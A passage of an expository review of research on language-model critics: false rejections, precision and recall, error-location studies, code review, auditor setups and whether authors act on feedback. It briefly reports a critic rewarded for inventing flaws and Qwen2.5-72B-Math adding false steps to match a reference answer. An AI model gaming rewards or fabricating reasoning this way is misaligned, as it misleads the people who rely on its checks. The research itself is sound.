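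Most experiments check only the critic's verdict, which makes the critic look better than it is. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 university-level proofs written by models, then asked other models to judge the same proofs and give reasons. They scored each judgment twice, once on the verdict alone and once on whether the reasons also matched the experts' notes.

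| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of the proofs it correctly rejected. An author who receives such a critique learns that the proof fails but may look for the error in the wrong place. Weaker models can do worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), 30% to 75% of the correct rejections from one weak pairing of Qwen models were "lucky", meaning the judge had not done the work needed to justify them.

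Training can encourage a model to invent errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a critic rewarded only for giving a flawed proof the right score can earn full reward even if the flaws it describes aren't real. They trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and included its rating in the critic's reward. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scoring accuracy did not change. The second model also supplied those quality ratings, so a human grader might find a smaller gain.

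A critique can also make a useful remark but reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a solution to the pen problem says that 12 pens make five packs, then charges for four packs and gets the correct total of $7. A critic that points out the slip and declares $7 wrong has made a false rejection, but correcting the slip would still improve the solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 reasoning traces and found 24 with a right final answer and an error in the working. In 22 of them the error did not undermine the answer, for example because it concerned a side claim or the model repaired it later. The other two reached the right answer without a valid argument.

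A critique can contain false statements and still be worth acting on. The rating guide in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has separate scores for a critique's correctness and its strength, because adding a false claim to a good critique typically lowers the first but not the second.

### Recall, precision and false rejection

Suppose a critic judges 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong.

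| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 (missed errors) | 40 |
| Right answers | 6 (false rejections) | 54 | 60 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, 30 out of 36, or 83%. The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that the critic rejects, 6 out of 60, or 10%. Some papers use "false positive" to mean an invented error, while others, including work by Kong and colleagues, use it to mean a wrong answer that the critic accepts.

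Recall and the false-rejection rate describe the critic, but precision also depends on the author. If q is the share of answers that are wrong, s is recall and f is the false-rejection rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sq}{sq + f(1-q)}.$$

If a better author gets only 10 answers in 100 wrong, the same critic catches 7.5 of them on average and rejects 9 correct ones. Its precision falls from 83% to 45%, so more than half of its complaints are now wrong and the author can no longer rely on them.

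Critics differ in which mistake they make more often. The best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) were Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, and about 60 to 65% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. In every pairing of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critics also endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. Some critics endorse answers without checking them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the weakest reviewer often restated the author's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct.

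In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In nearly all of those 95 cases, it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real fault. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. On 31 problems that the models both solved and judged, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. The correlation was 0.21 when the judging score also counted valid proofs, because some of the models that wrote the best proofs rejected too many valid ones.

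### The 2023 case against the critic

Two experiments from 2023 did much to establish the view that critique, more than revision, limits how well models correct their answers. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separately tested whether models could find errors and whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn had written to five kinds of puzzle. People marked the first faulty step in solutions to four kinds, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it for the fifth.

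Five models then had to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy overall when it judged each step separately. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3%, PaLM 2 24.7%, Gemini Pro 16.1% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 14.8%. The models also invented more errors when they checked more thoroughly, as accuracy on faultless solutions fell when the prompts moved from one question per solution to a reasoned check of every step.

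Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could fix an error when given its true location. They cut the solution off just before the faulty step, had the model generate that step again up to eight times until it differed from the original, and let it continue from there. As a control, they did the same at a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | PaLM 2's accuracy at locating errors, best prompt |
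|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 55.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 38.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 23.7% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Giving the models the error's location led to between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many repairs as a random restart. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes, and they called the models' ability to correct them robust. The second claim is hard to accept, because PaLM 2 failed to repair most of its wrong answers on every puzzle, even with the true location. On three of the five puzzles, its accuracy at locating errors was higher than its repair rate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the accuracy figure also counts solutions with no error and uses whichever prompt worked best, but they give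 little reason to think that PaLM 2 fixed errors more easily than it found them.

Even when the model was given the true location of an error, rewriting the faulty step turned some right answers into wrong ones, because a few solutions had reached the right answer despite the error. On the puzzle with shuffled objects, PaLM 2 lost 6.7% of its right answers this way. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

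Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied how well models explain errors rather than how well they locate them. Models wrote programs for coding challenges, and automatic tests checked each program and returned an error message if it failed. A model then explained what had gone wrong, and the model that had written the program used the explanation to write a new version. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama solved more problems than they did with their own explanations or by writing the same number of programs from scratch.

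Sixteen programmers wrote feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, two pieces per program. GPT-4 also wrote two pieces for each program, then attempted 25 repairs from every piece of feedback.

| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed, programmers' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
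| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programmers' feedback led to 1.58 times as many working repairs as GPT-4's. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also admitted uncertainty in seven cases, which GPT-4 never did. They rarely wrote any code, so the model revising the program was not just copying their solutions. But they proposed large changes slightly more often than GPT-4 (23 times against 18), and advice to use a different method altogether solves part of the problem for the model.

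### What a better critic leaves open

Both experiments improved the critique and kept the author the same so, like the oracle experiments, they show that critiques matter but not that the author makes full use of them. In the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, the author never read a critique, because the procedure forced it to rewrite the faulty step. With the programmers' feedback, nearly half of GPT-4's repairs still failed, as did 85% of those on the hardest problems.

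The GPT-4 figures allow a rough comparison of the critic and author roles. GPT-4's feedback seemed accurate in 48 of 80 cases, or 60%. If inaccurate feedback never led to a repair, GPT-4 succeeded about 56% of the time when its feedback was accurate (33.3% divided by 60%). The same calculation for the programmers' feedback gives 58%. On these estimates, a perfect critic would have raised the repair rate from 33% to between 56% and 58%, and a perfect author relying on GPT-4's feedback would have raised it to 60%.

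An author sometimes repairs a program despite bad advice. Allowing for that lowers the estimate for a perfect critic and raises the one for a perfect author. These figures are imprecise because the accuracy ratings came from a quick reading, but they do not show that the critic is the bottleneck. Later author models also failed to act on near-perfect feedback, as the next section describes.

### Errors in plain sight

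*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether critics miss errors only because they cannot solve the problem, in which case giving them a correct solution should help a great deal. The models read wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems and harder competition problems. They knew that each solution was wrong and had only to name the first faulty step. Along with each wrong solution, they saw either the problem alone, the problem and a reference solution, or the problem and a version of the wrong solution that the model itself had corrected using the reference.

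| Critic | Arithmetic: problem only | With reference | With corrected version | Competition: problem only | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

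Even with a reference solution, GPT-4o missed the faulty step in more than a third of the solutions to arithmetic problems and over half of those to competition problems, partly because a reference may take a different route from the solution under review. A corrected version that follows the original step by step usually made the error easier to locate. A model's ability to solve the problem itself was only weakly related to whether it would find the error.

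Qwen2.5-72B-Math is specialized in solving mathematics problems, but when it corrected a faulty solution, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later so that the result would match the reference. In one such case, it could solve the same step correctly on its own.

A critic may also overlook an error because of whose text it appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is

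$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own text}}{\text{share corrected in the user's text}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when the same errors are in its own text instead of the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's text and 28% in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected errors in their own text more often than in the user's.

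These models could correct the errors but did not start checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3-0324's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model making a mistake and then correcting it. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which include such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

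Tsui's headline figure overstates how much this effect matters for critique-and-revise loops. Tsui planted the errors, and some were trivial. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest both in their own answers and in the user's message. Most loops also use a new request to ask the model to check the draft, so it doesn't have to interrupt its own answer to correct an error.

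### Rejecting correct programs

In code review, recent models seldom miss an error in a short program, but they do report errors that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. The more they asked for, the more often the models rejected correct programs.

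*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer, mostly small models: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, MiMo V2.6 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. Farrag also checked whether the programs labeled correct were correct. For one of the three benchmarks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed.

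| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | not given | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after examining disputed programs | 3.7% | not given | 5.9% |

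Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections in every comparison, but the overall rate fell to less than half the original. Newer models and different settings account for part of the drop, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Much of the rest came from correcting wrong labels. Of the 424 programs that had passed the stronger tests, 79 failed on inputs that the requirement allows, and the models had often been right to reject them.

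Asking the models for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict barely changed how many buggy programs they accepted: 0.8%, compared with 1.0% for a verdict only. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strictest sets of tests. Language models acting as judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. In short functions with one known bug, these critics could almost always locate the error, unlike the critics of mathematical proofs.

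The extra false rejections matter most when bugs are rare. Farrag estimates from the final labels that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, 34.7% of the fuller prompt's rejections would fall on correct code. With 30 buggy programs in 100, the figure is 12.1%. But a false rejection does not always lead to a wrong answer. Among programs that still counted as correct after the disputed cases, 28.9% of the proposed fixes broke the program or failed to run. The others passed the tests, so in a revision loop they would have been unnecessary edits.

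Stronger models rejected fewer of the programs labeled correct. With the fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the stronger models' rejection rates by about 2 percentage points and the weaker models' by about 8.

These rates use the labels from before Farrag examined the disputed programs, so they don't show that the stronger models are better critics. A flawless critic would have rejected all 79 defective programs that had been labelled correct, giving it an apparent false-rejection rate of 18.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected about 16 programs in total, so it must have accepted at least 60 or so of the defective ones. Only 29 of the 79 fail solely at numeric limits, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore.

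Farrag also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra, which could run programs as well as read them. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. At these rates, if only one program in ten were buggy, about 38% of the programs it rejected would be buggy. The labels are again the earlier ones, so some of the 26 may have real defects.

Being able to run code helped the agent less than it could have. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, all of which ended in a rejection. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken.

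### Checking the critique before the author sees it

One remedy for invented errors is a second critic that reviews the first one's comments. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), an author writes a program, a critic reviews it, and an auditor challenges the review, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The critic and auditor exchange comments for up to five rounds while the program stays unchanged. The author edits it only after they agree, and the process then repeats with the new version.

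| Arrangement | Models involved | Solved, of 105 coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% |
| Author critiques itself | 1 | 77% |
| One critic | 2 | 77% |
| Two independent critics | 3 | 75% |
| Three critics and a model that merges their reviews | 5 | 82% |
| Critic and auditor | 3 | 87% |

The gain over a single critic is 10 points, or about ten problems. Some of that gain may come from extra revision rather than from the auditor, because the author edited its program once with a single critic but could go through several rounds of review and editing with an auditor. A fairer comparison would give the single critic the same number of rounds.

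In a separate test of review quality, Qiu and Gill compared the models' comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Adding an auditor to a single critic at first lowered the score from 0.495 to 0.457. In one case, the critic approved a change and the auditor found a real bug. The critic replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the auditor accepted it, and the final review omitted the bug. In another, the auditor accepted all of the critic's tentative concerns and added one of its own.

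Qiu and Gill then required the auditor to indicate whether its objection rested on specific code. If the objection did not, the critic had to cite code that confirmed its own comment or drop the comment. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five arrangements tested. Qiu and Gill seem to have designed the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so it may work less well on new code.

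On 500 real software issues, Claude Code with a critic and auditor fixed 75.2%, compared with 71.6% without review, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Qiu and Gill did not test a critic without an auditor on these issues. One of the failures came from an objection the critic raised on an issue that asked for a single new option in the astronomy library Astropy. The objection concerned what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The auditor did not filter it out, the model writing the patch added code to handle it, and the patch failed its tests. Without review, the same model had solved the issue with a smaller patch.

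An auditor that checks only the critic's comments can remove invented errors, but it has to examine the answer itself to find missed ones. Several independent critiques of the same answer can help find missed errors. Kong and colleagues ran their trained critic eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight verdicts were favorable. On 94 proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

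Keeping the earlier discussion from the second critic may also help. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic with memory of previous rounds accepted incomplete solutions to one problem seven times, and a fresh critic rejected all of them. On another problem, even with this safeguard, the system accepted a proof that human referees later rejected for relying on an unsupported claim. On a third, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions.

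## Sound critiques that the author does not act on

A sound critique improves an answer only if the author uses it. In several experiments, authors received accurate, detailed feedback and still gave wrong final answers. Researchers have described this as resistance, friction or neglect, but some of these authors may have tried to follow the feedback and failed.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

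An author ignores a critique if its revision does not attempt the change the critique calls for. An author that attempts the change but gets it wrong lacks the skill to make it, and a more forceful critique would not help.

The final answer often doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose an author has answered $23 to the pen problem, and the critic points out that $2 buys a pack of three. The author may ignore the critique, repeat its old calculation, 12 × $2 − $1, and answer $23 again. Or it may accept that $2 is the price of a pack but wrongly assume that Maya is buying 12 packs, which also gives $23.

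A changed answer is no more reliable as a sign that the author acted on the critique. If the author forgets the coupon and answers $24, it has changed its answer without correcting the mistake the critic pointed out. If it answers $7, it may have solved the problem again without using the critique.

Comparing answers before and after a critique is easy, but it gets cases like these wrong. Checking the revision against the critique is more accurate but needs a judge, usually another model. The clearest evidence that a model does not act on sound critiques comes from critiques that take almost no skill to follow, such as a request to rename a function.

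### Ten attempts with near-perfect feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tried to rule out bad feedback as the reason revisions fail. In their experiment, an author model answers a question and a program checks the answer. If it is wrong, a feedback model explains which step went wrong and how to fix it. The feedback model is given the correct answer and, for some benchmarks, a full worked solution. A filter hides the correct answer wherever it appears in the feedback. The author model then tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view, for up to ten rounds. Questions answered correctly are not attempted again, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

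The author models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and MMLU Pro.

The feedback had three levels of detail. The simplest was only a statement that the author model's answer was wrong. At the next level, the author model wrote the comment itself after seeing the correct answer. At the most detailed level, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment using the same information.

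More detailed feedback from GPT-4.1 mini raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy to 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the verdict alone. But progress slowed sharply after two to four attempts, and even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

The target accuracy is the score an ideal author would reach by making full use of the feedback it received. It is below 100% if some of the feedback was faulty. For example, if an author ends with 90 of 100 answers right, and 7 of its 10 remaining errors had good feedback while 3 had bad feedback, its target accuracy is 97%.

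Finding the target therefore requires judging why each error remained. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the attempts and comments for the two versions of Claude and assign a cause to each unsolved question.

| Benchmark | Author | Resistance to feedback | Bad feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
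| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Resistance accounts for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors. o4-mini labeled the errors. To check its labels, two people independently classified a sample, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time.

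### Whether resistance includes inability

The highest percentages come from very few errors. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven problems. On GPQA, the split of 85.7% to 14.3% would result from dividing seven errors six to one. TriviaQA and MMLU Pro had more errors to classify, and bad feedback explains at least a quarter of them. For both benchmarks, the feedback model had the final answer but no worked solution.

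The human check, which reportedly used 50 errors from each task, has a similar limit. Two models attempting 30 AIME problems each would have to fail nearly all of them to produce 50 errors, so the 96% must come mainly from the larger benchmarks.

The definition of resistance is a more serious problem. The instructions to o4-mini offered a separate label for problems too complicated for the author, but described resistance only as a failure "to incorporate feedback properly". That covers both an author that ignores a comment and one that tries to follow it but makes a mistake. In the pen problem, the author that charged Maya for 12 packs could count as resistant. The agreement between o4-mini and the human annotators shows that they applied the labels consistently, but not that the labels reliably show whether the author tried.

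Two further results suggest that some of the errors occur because the models can't do the task. Both versions of Claude multiplied five-digit numbers almost perfectly after feedback. On the same task in base 16, no model got above 20% in ten attempts, although the worked solution in the feedback hid only the final addition. Some of the base-16 feedback was faulty, which lowers the accuracy the models could have reached, but they still fell short of that lower level. A general reluctance to accept corrections should have hurt ordinary multiplication too.

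The other result comes from an attempt to stop the Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, from repeating failed answers. Jiang and colleagues had each model write 25 answers per round, with more randomness in later rounds, and discarded any that had already failed. Accuracy rose, so repetition had been part of the problem. But both models still missed their targets, even though they could repeat a failed answer only when all 25 were repeats. Most of the remaining errors were new wrong answers.

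Results on multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro and its predecessor MMLU are better evidence that authors ignore feedback. Each MMLU question has four options, so an author that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts. Instead, authors often returned to the same one or two options round after round. Avoiding an option already marked wrong takes no knowledge of the subject, so these authors ignored at least the verdict that their answer was wrong.

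A model can be right to keep its answer after a critique, because the answer key can be wrong. In one published example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. It answers wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and keeps that answer after GPT-4.1 mini hints at another crop. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat, so there was good reason to keep the answer.

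### What might cause resistance

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models resist feedback and found little support for most of them. Llama-3.3's accuracy after feedback was not consistently related to the subject's familiarity, measured by how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages of the people and things in a question. Llama 4 Scout was also no more resistant on longer calculations, improving more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

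The failures also do not come from a single set of questions that are too hard for every model. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two. Of the 14 such AIME problems, all three failed five.

Whether a model's confidence is linked to how it responds to feedback depends on how confidence is measured. In an early version of their study, Jiang and colleagues used the average probability that a model gave to each token of its first answer, and found no link with improvement. The published version uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. By this measure, models were more likely to resist feedback on questions where they were confident. The two results are compatible, since a model can vary its wording while always giving the same answer.

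Asking models whether they accept the feedback does not help predict what they will do. In more than 95% of cases, they said they understood the feedback and were willing to change their minds, then failed to correct their answers. This is again consistent with either explanation, because a model can understand a correction without being able to carry it out. Jiang and colleagues suggest training authors to use feedback but did not test this.

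### Critiques that never reach the final answer

An author may also fail to act on a critique because of how the system delivers it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues examined this by comparing two systems on 4,181 olympiad-level problems: a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer, and a discussion among peers. Copies of gpt-oss-120b filled every role.

In the pipeline, a planner outlines a solution, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back. The reviewer's comment goes into a separate "advice" field in the next prompt. The executor can leave its answer unchanged, and the pipeline can submit it despite the reviewer's objection.

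In the discussion, three peers share one conversation and one current answer. Any peer can reject that answer and propose a replacement. The group submits an answer only if all three approve it, so an objection is much harder to ignore.

| | Pipeline with reviewer | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that were correct (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
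| Correct rejections followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Changed answers that were right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Correct rejections that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

Rejections of an answer were right more often in the pipeline than in the discussion, yet the pipeline solved fewer problems. After a correct rejection, the pipeline changed its answer in 1,766 of 5,253 cases, compared with 4,876 of 5,214 in the discussion.

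The repair rate is the share of answers that changed multiplied by the share of changed answers that were right. If the pipeline had changed its answer as often as the discussion did but kept its own success rate, it would have repaired 14.1% of the errors its reviewer caught (93.5% × 15.1%). If it had kept its low rate of change but matched the discussion's success rate, it would have repaired 10.3%. Low uptake therefore reduced repairs more than the low success rate did, though the pipeline's revisions were also half as likely to succeed as the discussion's. This assumes that the additional changes would have succeeded as often as the actual ones.

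The comparison overstates how differently the authors responded to criticism. It counts any new answer as acting on the critique, whether or not the change follows from it. In the discussion, the peer who objects can also supply the replacement answer, so no separate author has to be convinced. The discussion also caught more errors and used about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline.

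The pipeline left 48.8% of wrong first answers unchanged, but the formula Yang and colleagues used also counts wrong answers that the reviewer had approved. The reviewer missed about a quarter of all wrong answers, so up to half of the unchanged ones may result from missed errors rather than ignored critiques.

One transcript shows how a correct objection can go unused. The problem defines a sequence by

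$$a_{n+1} = a_n^2 - 2^{-(2020\cdot 2^n - 1)}$$

and asks for the largest starting value that keeps it bounded. The correct value is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, but the executor answered 1. The reviewer objected that some starting values above 1 also work and sent the problem back to the planner, with an instruction to change the answer to √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline submitted 1.

The reviewer's proposed value is slightly too small, although Yang and colleagues present it as a useful correction that the solver failed to adopt. Squaring the correct value gives 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹ + 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰, not 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹, so copying the reviewer's value would have been a miscorrection. The pipeline also allows only two rounds of review before each submission, and this was the second, so neither the planner nor the executor could respond before the answer was submitted.

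Yang and colleagues then tried changes within the pipeline to make the executor act on critiques more often. In one version, the executor had to begin its reply with "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted" and then restate the point, but it could do this without changing its answer. Final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and the share of correct rejections followed by a changed answer fell from 33.6% to 20% or less.

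In another version, the reviewer's comment appeared beside the current answer in the executor's main context. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, but the executor changed its answer after fewer than 25% of correct rejections, still a lower rate than in the original pipeline. The gain in accuracy therefore did not come from the executor acting more often on the critiques that Yang and colleagues counted. The researchers suggest that the new layout helped the executor before the reviewer made those critiques.

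A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B also shows that acting on more correct critiques does not guarantee higher accuracy. On 835 problems, answers changed after 74.2% of correct rejections in the discussion but only 9.2% in the pipeline, yet the pipeline solved more of the problems (65.6% versus 58.7%). Peers that readily change their answers also respond to mistaken objections, and in the main experiment the pipeline was much better at keeping right answers when its reviewer was wrong.

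### Feedback checked request by request

A more direct way to measure uptake is to list what each critique asks for and check whether the revision does it. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQ@K* with recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had several attempts at a task, usually five, with feedback after every failure.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the revisions without knowing which model had written them or whether they had passed. It listed each change requested in the feedback and labeled the request valid, invalid, unclear or open to interpretation. An invalid request might come from a test that contradicts the task. It then judged whether the revision satisfied each request fully, partly or not at all, and quoted the revision as evidence.

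The final count excludes 131 revisions whose feedback contained no valid request and 62 on faulty coding tasks. Of the remaining 842 revisions, 367 (44%) satisfied every request, 289 (34%) satisfied at least one in full or in part, and 186 (22%) satisfied none.

These labels separate uptake from final success, which most earlier measures do not. But a model assigned them, and three of the authors were also versions of Claude. When Claude Sonnet independently labeled 165 of the revisions, it chose the same category 80% of the time. Agreement was lowest on questions that require specialist knowledge, where it is often hard to tell whether a revision meets a request. Requests that the previous attempt had already met also counted as satisfied, so the labels may overstate uptake.

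Some revisions changed a lot without addressing the critique. In one task, a model advising on side jobs had instructions to decline unrelated questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. In later attempts it kept answering and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions. A measure based on changed answers would have counted these changes as uptake. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

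Other authors sometimes resubmitted their work unchanged. On two sets of short Python tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the failed program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an identical program.

In one of these tasks, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the task description gave a different name. The feedback showed the name the tests used. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its program unchanged twice. Its fourth response identified the mismatch as "a copy-paste error" but still kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function after one round of feedback and passed. Either model can easily rename a function, so Qwen3 Coder Flash's error was a failure of uptake.

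The same four models differed much more in how they used feedback than in how well they solved the problems without it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within five attempts, either starting afresh each time or reading a report of up to two failed tests before trying again.

| Author | MBPP Pro, no feedback | MBPP Pro, test reports | HumanEval Pro, no feedback | HumanEval Pro, test reports |
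|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 97.8% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 77.0% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 67.4% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

On HumanEval Pro, the four models' scores lie within 11 points of one another without feedback but span 52 points with it. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest score without feedback and the second highest with it. A program generated the feedback in the same way for every model, so differences in critic quality cannot explain the wider spread.

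The ability to use feedback also seems separate from the ability to succeed through repeated guessing. Across 26 pairings of a model with a non-coding benchmark, the gain from four more independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from four revisions after feedback (−0.08). The estimate is imprecise, partly because 11 pairings gained nothing from independent attempts.

These results are more encouraging than the plateaus in *Feedback Friction*. On AdvancedIF, a test of following detailed instructions, seven models solved 93% to 100% of 30 tasks within five attempts when feedback listed the failed requirements. Without feedback, they solved 50% to 83%. Yen and colleagues also cite RefineBench, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models scored close to perfect with targeted feedback but improved little when reviewing their own work.

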